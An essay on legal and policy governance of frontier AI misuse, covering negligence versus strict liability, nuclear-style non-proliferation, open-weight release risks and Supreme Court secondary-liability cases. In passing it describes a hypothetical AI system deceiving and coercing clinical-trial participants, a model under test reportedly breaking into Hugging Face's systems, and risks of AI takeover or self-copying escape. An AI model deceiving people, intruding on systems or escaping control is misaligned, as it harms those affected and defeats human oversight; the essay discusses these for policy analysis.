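The opposite extreme is the view that developers should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan attributes this view to Ng and calls it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He says little else about where liability should begin, but he describes a case in which a model gives a user information that helps them to commit suicide. The developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of the user's distress. Ramakrishnan writes that courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims but shouldn't rule them all out. The model's usefulness to other people explains why the developer released it, but not why the developer skipped the monitoring.

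*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Ng's position. It predicts that all other software will come to depend on AI as a platform, like the internet and electricity now, and it calls tort liability a "suboptimal way of governing user misuse of platform technologies" because those misuses are so varied. This is a reasonable objection to strict liability, but it is less persuasive against negligence, under which judges can dismiss whole categories of claims by ruling that the defendant had no duty of care. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should often do so early in misuse cases, before the cost of litigation makes developers overcautious. The maker of the coding tutor could then win quickly, while a developer that had ignored an obvious precaution would still face a jury.

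### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance and tort law, starts *Your AI Breaks It?* with dynamite and pet tigers. If your neighbor's tiger bites off your hand, the neighbor has to compensate you, however careful they were. The law treats a few activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and create large risks even when people do them carefully. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI development similarly.

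*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to a Lawfare article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who thought that tort law should play an "important, albeit subsidiary" part alongside regulation. Weil sees the basic problem as developers imposing risks on other people without bearing the cost. Governments can tax a ton of carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much harm it does. Nobody knows how much risk a particular decision by an AI company adds, so a tax wouldn't work, but once a harm has happened, a court can often trace it to a particular system.

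Weil gives two reasons to prefer strict liability to negligence. Courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, and developers would have a reason to look for new safety measures. Negligence, as he sees it, only requires well-established measures, which matters a lot if those aren't good enough.

In a later manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil adds that under negligence law, courts can fault someone for doing a dangerous thing carelessly but not for choosing to do it at all. The usual example is a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. This puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it negligent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts tolerate scenic detours because society does, and that society doesn't similarly tolerate the release of dangerous AI systems. Courts have also said that a drug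 company can be negligent merely for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. So a jury could find that a developer was negligent to release a model, even if no further precaution would have made it safe.

### Subsidies for the lost benefits

Weil accepts that AI produces benefits that developers can't charge for. He thinks the government should pay for those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave others to pay for the harm. Strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceeded the benefits. In the coding tutor example, the developer would pay for the $30 million of damage, and a subsidy would cover some of the $80 million of benefits that it couldn't collect.

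Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such a subsidy, given how many unpredictable uses a foundation model has. His other objection applies even if the subsidy is lavish. Suppose someone asks a model for code that probably has an innocent purpose but could hurt a third party. The developer gets the same subsidy whether the model provides the code or refuses, but avoids the risk of a lawsuit only if the model refuses, so the developer will make it refuse. To correct this, the government would have to reward particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances. That would take a great deal of expertise, and no such program is likely soon.

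This objection seems right about code, email and medical advice, where the benefits are large and spread across millions of conversations. It is weaker where legitimate users would lose little from a refusal. Weil argues that if developers can reduce the risks without giving up much of the benefit, liability will mostly push them to do that. Refusing to give strangers detailed help with a dangerous pathogen may be one such way to reduce risk. Whether strict liability suppresses valuable answers therefore depends on the kind of misuse.

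### When the developer can't pay either

Wentworth wanted sellers to pay because some users could do more damage than they could afford to pay for. The worst misuses of AI could bankrupt the developer too, and liability is a weaker deterrent against harm on that scale. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs one trillion dollars or five.

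Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability altogether. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programs to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The table adds expected losses calculated from his figures. The last column is the program's cost plus the developer's own expected loss under strict liability, which can't exceed $5 billion times the chance of catastrophe.

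| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to society | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic program. If the rule is instead negligence, and courts regard the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on that program and owe nothing. That is less than the basic program's expected cost to it of $60 million, so it chooses the advanced program. But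 if courts required the comprehensive program, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence improves the developer's choice but doesn't lead it to choose the comprehensive program.

Weil's solution is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be split among the 100 victims, giving each an extra $20 million in punitive damages. Weil's example is a malfunction, but a small attack that could easily have been much worse might count as a near miss too. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can force a company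 to change its behavior even when the benefits outweigh the harm. That objection is weaker here, since the extra payment is supposed to match the risk.

As Weil acknowledges, courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. In the clinical trial, the multiple would be 200. The scheme also works only if there are near misses to punish. If developers and their insurers expect none, they may still take too much risk.

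Developers might also misjudge the risks and release a model despite the threat of liability. Weil would therefore have legislatures require them to carry insurance coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. Developers would then have to persuade an insurer, which is a more cautious party, before the release.

Neither rule does much to encourage developers to investigate risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that tests its products thoroughly and records what it finds also creates evidence that people can use to sue it. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because proof that a company knew of a danger could still increase what it pays. He concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulators who check developers' work in advance.

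### Strict liability for the most dangerous capabilities

A compromise would keep negligence for ordinary misuse and impose strict liability only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Designing new pathogens would count as such a capability, but sending emails efficiently wouldn't. Scholars have moved toward such mixed approaches. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that different harms from AI should fall under different rules, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes strict liability across the board as a "siren song".

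Courts would find the compromise hard to adopt on their own. They have generally applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, and have refused to apply it to sellers. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common usage. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to show that the activity is uncommon. Oddly, the case for strict liability would then weaken as more companies released dangerous models.

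Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after an OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for the harm, however careful they had been. But he acknowledges another obstacle, which is that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, while many cyberattacks cause only financial loss or data theft.

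Legislatures can remove these obstacles by passing a law. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes one. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The full text of the bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Startups, university researchers, end users and businesses that only deploy a model would be exempt.

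The Future of Life Institute bases its threshold on how much harm occurs and how powerful the model is, not on which capability caused the harm. It would count harm over any 12 months as well as in a single event, so a general-purpose model that contributed to 100 unrelated killings in a year might meet the threshold even if it did nothing unusually dangerous in any one case. Developers of open-weight models would be liable for five years after release, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm. That condition brings back one of the questions courts ask in negligence cases.

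Drawing a line based on capabilities is also difficult. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. These models differ in risk. He thinks the only sensible way to decide which are abnormally dangerous is to ask how much justification each release needs, which is already the question in negligence law.

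He also thinks there may sometimes be good reason to release a model with dangerous abilities. Once many people have models that can hack, releasing another might help defenders more than attackers. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the additional attacks without giving it credit for the attacks its model helped defenders stop. This objection is stronger for hacking than for designing pathogens, since far more people have a legitimate need to find flaws in software than to design a new disease.

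## The case for treating frontier AI like a controlled dual-use technology

Governments license exports of uranium centrifuges and the ingredients of nerve gas, inspect plants and require records of who has what, rather than relying on lawsuits to keep these goods away from terrorists. People who hold the third position think that the most dangerous frontier models resemble these goods more than they resemble operating systems. The comparison supports a duty to take precautions, and blame comes from neglecting that duty. A company that sells centrifuge parts has to find out who its customers are and get permission before it ships the parts abroad, even though nobody assumes it wants them to build a bomb. If it doesn't, it is at fault, even if most of its customers only want reactor fuel.

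### How nuclear controls work

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with a higher share, so fuel producers *enrich* it, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. A uranium bomb needs far more enrichment than reactor fuel. A bomb can also use plutonium, which is made in a reactor. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing such *fissile material* the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

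Non-proliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors obtain a dangerous capability, therefore concentrates on the material and the equipment that makes it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear facilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes much of this work as accounting. Officials use inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers to track uranium from the mine through enrichment to disposal. They pay particular attention to a country's enrichment capacity, which determines its *breakout time*, the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

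The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but that didn't defeat the controls, because a design is little use without fissile material. Sastry and colleagues give the controls some of the credit for the absence of nuclear terrorism over nearly 80 years. They acknowledge that illegal supply networks helped North Korea build its weapons.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more skeptical about controls on technology. Early uranium enrichment consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, but by the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and by 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges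 with minimal resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Because secret plants are very hard to detect, Kemp suggests that policymakers may have to return to asking why countries want the bomb.

If Kemp is right, many countries lack nuclear weapons mainly because they don't want them. That offers little reassurance about terrorists, whose motives are harder to change with a treaty. But even a cafeteria-sized plant requires a skilled team, $20 million and several years of work that nobody notices, so a lack of means may well stop terrorists more effectively than it stops governments.

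### The argument for AI

An influential early version of the argument for AI comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models by their danger, as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. In outline, the argument is:

1. Some models could help people to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic.
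2. Nobody could make good the harm afterward.
3. Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, nobody can recall them.
4. So developers must take precautions before they release such a model, and perhaps before they train it.

On the first step, Anderljung and colleagues didn't think any 2023 model was dangerous enough, but they argued that regulators should assume the next generation might be, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody can test for all of them. In 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

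The second step explains why the argument covers so few models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only those that could do harm so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient". An insurer can pay for a crashed car, but a terrorist who started a pandemic could never pay for the damage, and the developer of the model they used probably couldn't either.

The third step is the main reason to treat open-weight models differently from hosted ones. If people misuse a hosted model in an unforeseen way, its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, where anyone could copy them. Thieves could also post the weights of a model that its developer never meant to release, so the argument also implies a duty to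 guard the weights. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than could train one.

Other products share AI's irreversibility. Nobody can recall every copy of a published book or an old operating system. But developers often discover what a product can do only after the public has it, and they rely on being able to correct their mistakes. This is a reasonable way to find flaws in email software but a poor way to learn that a model can help start a pandemic.

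For the fourth step, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, and use them to decide whether and how to release each model. A chatbot that could answer schoolchildren's biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could help invent vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, would need safeguards such as identity checks for users. If an assistant could design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, its developer shouldn't release it and should consider deleting it.

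Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a government license to release the most dangerous models, and possibly to develop them, though they thought licenses might be excessive for the models of 2023. American law already requires most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they only do research.

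Later works developed the nuclear comparison. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium and proposes international institutions modeled on the nuclear ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules with inspections. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ. That may be enough for diplomats, but anyone who relies on the comparison to argue that AI developers owe the same precautions as centrifuge makers has to show that their products are alike.

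### Uranium, chips and weights

The comparison works best for the chips used in training. In Sastry and colleagues' version, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data center to an enrichment plant and the trained model to enriched uranium. Enriching uranium and training a model are both long, difficult and expensive. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

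Chips are harder to detect than uranium once they leave the factory. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can find it with detectors, and inspectors can match its radiation to its chemical properties. A smuggled chip emits no such radiation, a limitation that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also emphasizes. A large data center is easier to spot because it may use as much electricity as a city, but that doesn't help to find people who have downloaded a frontier model rather than trained one.

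The comparison is much weaker for the weights because, unlike enriched uranium, a model can be copied any number of times. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own fissile material, whereas a spy who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accordingly likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, but not in how it spreads. This difference makes controls harder to enforce and a careless release more serious than the publication of a bomb design.

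Enriched uranium also has few uses. Someone who asks for it probably wants to run a reactor, do research, make medical isotopes or build a bomb, and an official can ask which. People may want a frontier model for almost anything, and withholding it could deprive millions of something useful.

Chemicals are a closer match. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of both some inks and mustard gas, and manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these peaceful uses but sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, with the tightest limits on those that have almost no peaceful use. Factories that handle more than a certain amount of the others have to declare it and may face inspection. Similarly, an AI developer could let everybody use a hosted model for email but restrict its most advanced help with viruses to scientists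 whose identity the developer has checked. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't separate its users this way, although it can try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

The politics differ too. Hatz notes that there is no consensus about the dangers of AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima, and that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. A 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Hatz reviews one account in which the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The threat of terrorists using AI might give the United States and China a similar common interest. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*,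 a collection of essays by participants in a US-China dialogue, considers whether the two countries could cooperate against it.

### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts much of the argument but not its usual conclusion. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody would attempt them and that society isn't ready. But she thinks that trying to indefinitely prevent such models from spreading would fail and would restrict people's freedom.

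Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a *frontier target* concerns the most capable models at any given time. These take more and more chips to train, so a government can keep track of the few organizations with enough chips. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. Once one model has that ability, the cost of making another like it falls quickly. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, because smallpox remains just as deadly after a better model comes out.

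Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner says that nuclear technology, fortunately, didn't develop this way. Kemp's history suggests that for a couple of decades it did, as enrichment plants shrank to the size of a cafeteria. But according to Nextgov, Kemp also says the technology needed for nuclear weapons has not advanced since. The cost of a given AI ability, by contrast, keeps falling.

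Toner proposes using the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security against hacking, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To guard against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, watch for outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these measures as a sketch, not as expert recommendations. Better forecasts would also help people start preparing sooner.

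She doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer might be too short, or someone might find a way to make already widespread models much better at hacking. Her argument also doesn't cover the risk that AI systems escape human control, a danger people have less experience with.

### Withholding some models anyway

Toner's plan depends on some withholding, because society would have no buffer in which to adapt if the first developer whose model could help a novice make a dangerous virus published the weights immediately. Toner accepts this and supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities. She suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation also want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides had common ground before she wrote. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had called adaptation "a crucial complement" to restricting what models can do, and Anderljung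 and colleagues wanted DNA companies to screen their orders.

If a dangerous ability will become easy to obtain anyway, withholding a model still prevents the harm from its misuse in the meantime, and some later harm if people use the time to prepare. The harm prevented could be large. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than making such models available only with good safeguards.

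Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, according to the essay. An extra 0.1 percent chance of such a pandemic each year would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate implies a chance about three times as high, or a deadlier pandemic. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. On these figures, a two-year delay would save about 200,000 lives on average, even if the models eventually spread. But the figures are guesses that depend heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. They also compare release with a world where nobody releases such a model, so one company's restraint would save far fewer lives if a rival had already released something similar.

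The essay advises people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing these models. It puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent and argues that open weights reduce this larger risk by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. The essay concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models. It says release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. It adds that the case for withholding models would be stronger once they could help develop new biological weapons. By the essay's reasoning, someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely than 30 percent should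 want to withhold models sooner.

People who would withhold models admit that doing so has drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues agree with Howard that open models help outside researchers and that strict rules could concentrate power in a few companies. They also warn that licenses could slow innovation, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that regulators could come to depend on the industry for expertise. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that serious enforcement would have to restrict even hosted access to capable models.

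These drawbacks would be much smaller for a one-year delay of a model with unusual skill in virology than for a permanent ban on open frontier models. Sometimes a developer might not need to withhold the whole model. The 2025 essay recommends removing dangerous virology data from the training material of open-weight models, and gives a rough guess that this might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. A determined terrorist could train the model on the missing data, but that would take extra work. Everyone else could still use the model for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

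## How makers of ordinary tools are really treated

The argument for excusing AI developers assumes that the makers of operating systems, search engines and laboratory equipment aren't to blame when people misuse their products. The law is an imperfect guide to blame, but it can help test this assumption because victims regularly sue toolmakers. In five cases between 1984 and 2026, the US Supreme Court considered whether companies were liable for wrongs that other people had committed with the companies' products. The companies won four of these cases and lost the one in which two firms had sought out wrongdoers as customers. But legislators have often been stricter than the judges, especially about hacking software, pill presses and equipment for growing germs.

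### Video recorders and file sharing

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that some owners were using to copy the studios' films and programs. The studios accused Sony of *contributory infringement*, which means helping someone else to infringe a copyright. They wanted damages from Sony and an order to stop it from making and selling the machines, but sought nothing from the owners.

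Sony won in 1984 by five votes to four. Stevens, in *Opinion of the Majority in Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios*, emphasized how people used the Betamax. Surveys by both sides had found that most owners mainly used it to record a program, watch it once later and then erase it, a use the Court considered lawful. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they didn't mind people recording their games at home. As far as the evidence showed, Sony's only contact with the people who copied programs was at the moment of sale.

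Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law about *staple articles of commerce*, which are goods with substantial lawful uses. The seller of a staple article isn't liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Otherwise the patent's owner would gain control over goods that the patent doesn't cover. Similarly, holding the maker of video recorders liable would have let two film studios decide whether anyone in America could buy one. The trial judge had made a similar point about typewriters, cameras and photocopiers, all of which technically contribute to infringement.

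This supports Ng's comparison with motors. But Stevens also distinguished Sony from businesses that could control the infringement. Earlier courts had held dance halls liable when the orchestras they hired played music without permission, but not landlords who rented out premises for a fixed sum and took no part in what happened there. Another court had held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records that an independent business sold inside them, because the chain took a share of the receipts and could police the sales. Sony was more like the landlord, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers is more like the dance hall, because it is still operating the chatbot when the misuse happens.

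The next case concerned Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Users had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs, and a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. An appeals court ruled for the two firms. It read the Sony decision to mean that the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew about particular infringements and failed to act. The firms didn't know who was copying what, because the files never passed through a central server.

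In its 2005 opinion, which WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization) reproduces, the Supreme Court rejected that reading. Judges can't presume that a company wants people to break the law just because its product makes this possible and it knows that some people will. But they can consider other evidence of what the company wants, and here they had plenty. Both firms tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. When users emailed to ask how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded, the firms helped them. The firms earned their money from advertisements, so more copying meant more income, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files.

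The lack of a filter would not have made the firms liable by itself, but it counted against them because other evidence showed that they wanted users to infringe. A developer that marketed its model to fraudsters could be liable for the same reason, even if many students used the model for homework. But the rule is little threat to mainstream AI companies, which forbid criminal uses and train their models to refuse them.

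### Terrorism and gun trafficking

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul for the Islamic State (ISIS). One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets victims recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their sites to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS material to people likely to be interested.

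In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some part in what ISIS did. But they were liable only if they had consciously and culpably participated in the attack itself, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their sites to plan it. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever was likely to watch it. The Court thought creating these sites was no more culpable than creating email or cell phones. Justice Clarence Thomas, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, added that we wouldn't normally accuse a phone company of aiding and abetting drug deals arranged by phone.

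Under this test, courts weigh how much a defendant helped together with how much it knew and intended, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. A chatbot that discusses one person's plans for an attack gives far more individual help than a website that carries a recruitment video among billions of others, so the platforms' victory doesn't mean AI developers would win too. A developer could still argue that the conversation was with its software and that nobody at the company knew about it.

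The sellers in the gun case were further from the crime. Mexico has a single gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but according to its government, as many as 90 percent of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers. It accused them of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, of failing to supervise those dealers, and of designing guns, such as Colt's "El Jefe" pistol, to appeal to drug cartels.

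A federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal misuse of guns. Mexico therefore had to show that the makers had knowingly broken gun laws, and it argued that they had done so by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The Court had little doubt that some dealers were selling to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had given no good reason to think that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. An ordinary merchant doesn't become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. The guns' designs didn't show that the makers were accomplices either because, as the summary on FindLaw (2025)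 explains, many law-abiding people also like military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names.

The Court contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Direct Sales was selling one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. Federal officials had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier, but it gave him special discounts on his largest orders. Morphine also has lawful uses, but that didn't protect a pharmacy that was promoting one customer's obviously illegal business.

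### Cox and its 163,148 notices

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, knew more than the gun makers did. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, and said this ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

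In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Copyright owners can prove this only by showing that the company induced the infringement, as in the Grokster case, or tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that this seems to reject an older standard, under which a company was liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners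 to hold online platforms liable, and includes AI in its examples.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. A notice identified only a connection, which might serve a household, a hospital or a university dormitory, so Cox didn't know who had done the copying. Sotomayor would have left open the possibility that a better-informed company could be liable for aiding and abetting. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who said another company had just cut him off for piracy, without being liable.

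Sotomayor contrasted this with the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court can treat them as having intended to help, even if they didn't want anyone to die. The same reasoning would cover a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a knife for a stabbing. So outside copyright, sufficiently specific knowledge can make a seller liable. Trademark law has a similar rule. Stevens noted in the Betamax case that a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying a merchant that it knows is passing off the goods as another company's.

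### What the five cases leave open

All five cases concern *secondary liability*, which is liability for somebody else's wrong. A company can be careless without being liable in this way. In the Mexican case, the Supreme Court wrote that failures to act rarely make a company an accomplice "even if in some sense blameworthy", and that responsible manufacturers might well put restrictions on their dealers. So the cases support only the claim that selling a lawful product, while knowing in general that some people will misuse it, doesn't make the seller a party to their crimes. They don't prove that toolmakers deserve no blame for misuse.

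The cases also don't settle whether a maker can be liable for negligence. Mexico's complaint was mostly that the gun makers had failed to take reasonable care. The Court didn't consider whether that was true, because Congress had barred such claims after a wave of lawsuits against the industry. The law that bars them doesn't protect AI developers, and gun makers would have had less need for it if everyone had agreed that the makers of misused products were never liable.

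The judges were also reluctant to make policy. Jackson objected that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). The Federalist Society summarizes her opinion as a defense of legislative rather than judicial control over guns. The majority in Cox was similarly unwilling to expand a kind of liability that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly mention. This is a good reason for judges not to invent new duties for toolmakers, but it doesn't apply to legislators.

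Congress had tried to give internet providers a reason to act. A 1998 law gives providers a defense against certain copyright claims if they reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor complained that the majority had made this defense pointless, since providers now have almost nothing to defend against. The majority answered that a law creating a defense doesn't also create the liability.

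### Hacking tools and operating systems

Security testers break into computer systems, with the owners' permission, to find flaws before criminals do. They often use the same programs as the criminals. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, generally requires countries that join to make it a crime to produce or sell a program designed mainly for offenses such as breaking into computers, if the supplier intends it to be used for such an offense. The article excludes authorized testing and the protection of computer systems, and countries can opt out of some of its requirements.

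This is stricter than the Betamax rule in one way, because a substantial lawful use doesn't excuse a program designed mainly for crime. But prosecutors still have to prove what the supplier intended, so someone who sells a password cracker to security testers in good faith is safe.

Under Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offense to make or supply something with the intention that someone use it for hacking. It is also an offense to supply it while believing that someone is likely to do so, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Read literally, the second offense might cover anybody who publishes a popular program for scanning networks, because among a million users somebody will almost certainly misuse it. The official guidance reduces this danger by having prosecutors consider factors such as whether the supplier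 sells the program through legitimate channels, how widely people use it for lawful purposes, and whether its maker developed it solely to commit crimes.

These laws have no separate exemption for general-purpose software. Microsoft is safe from liability under them because Windows isn't mainly for hacking and Microsoft doesn't intend anyone to hack with it. A company that released an AI model specially trained to break into computers would need to rely much more on evidence about its purpose and its customers.

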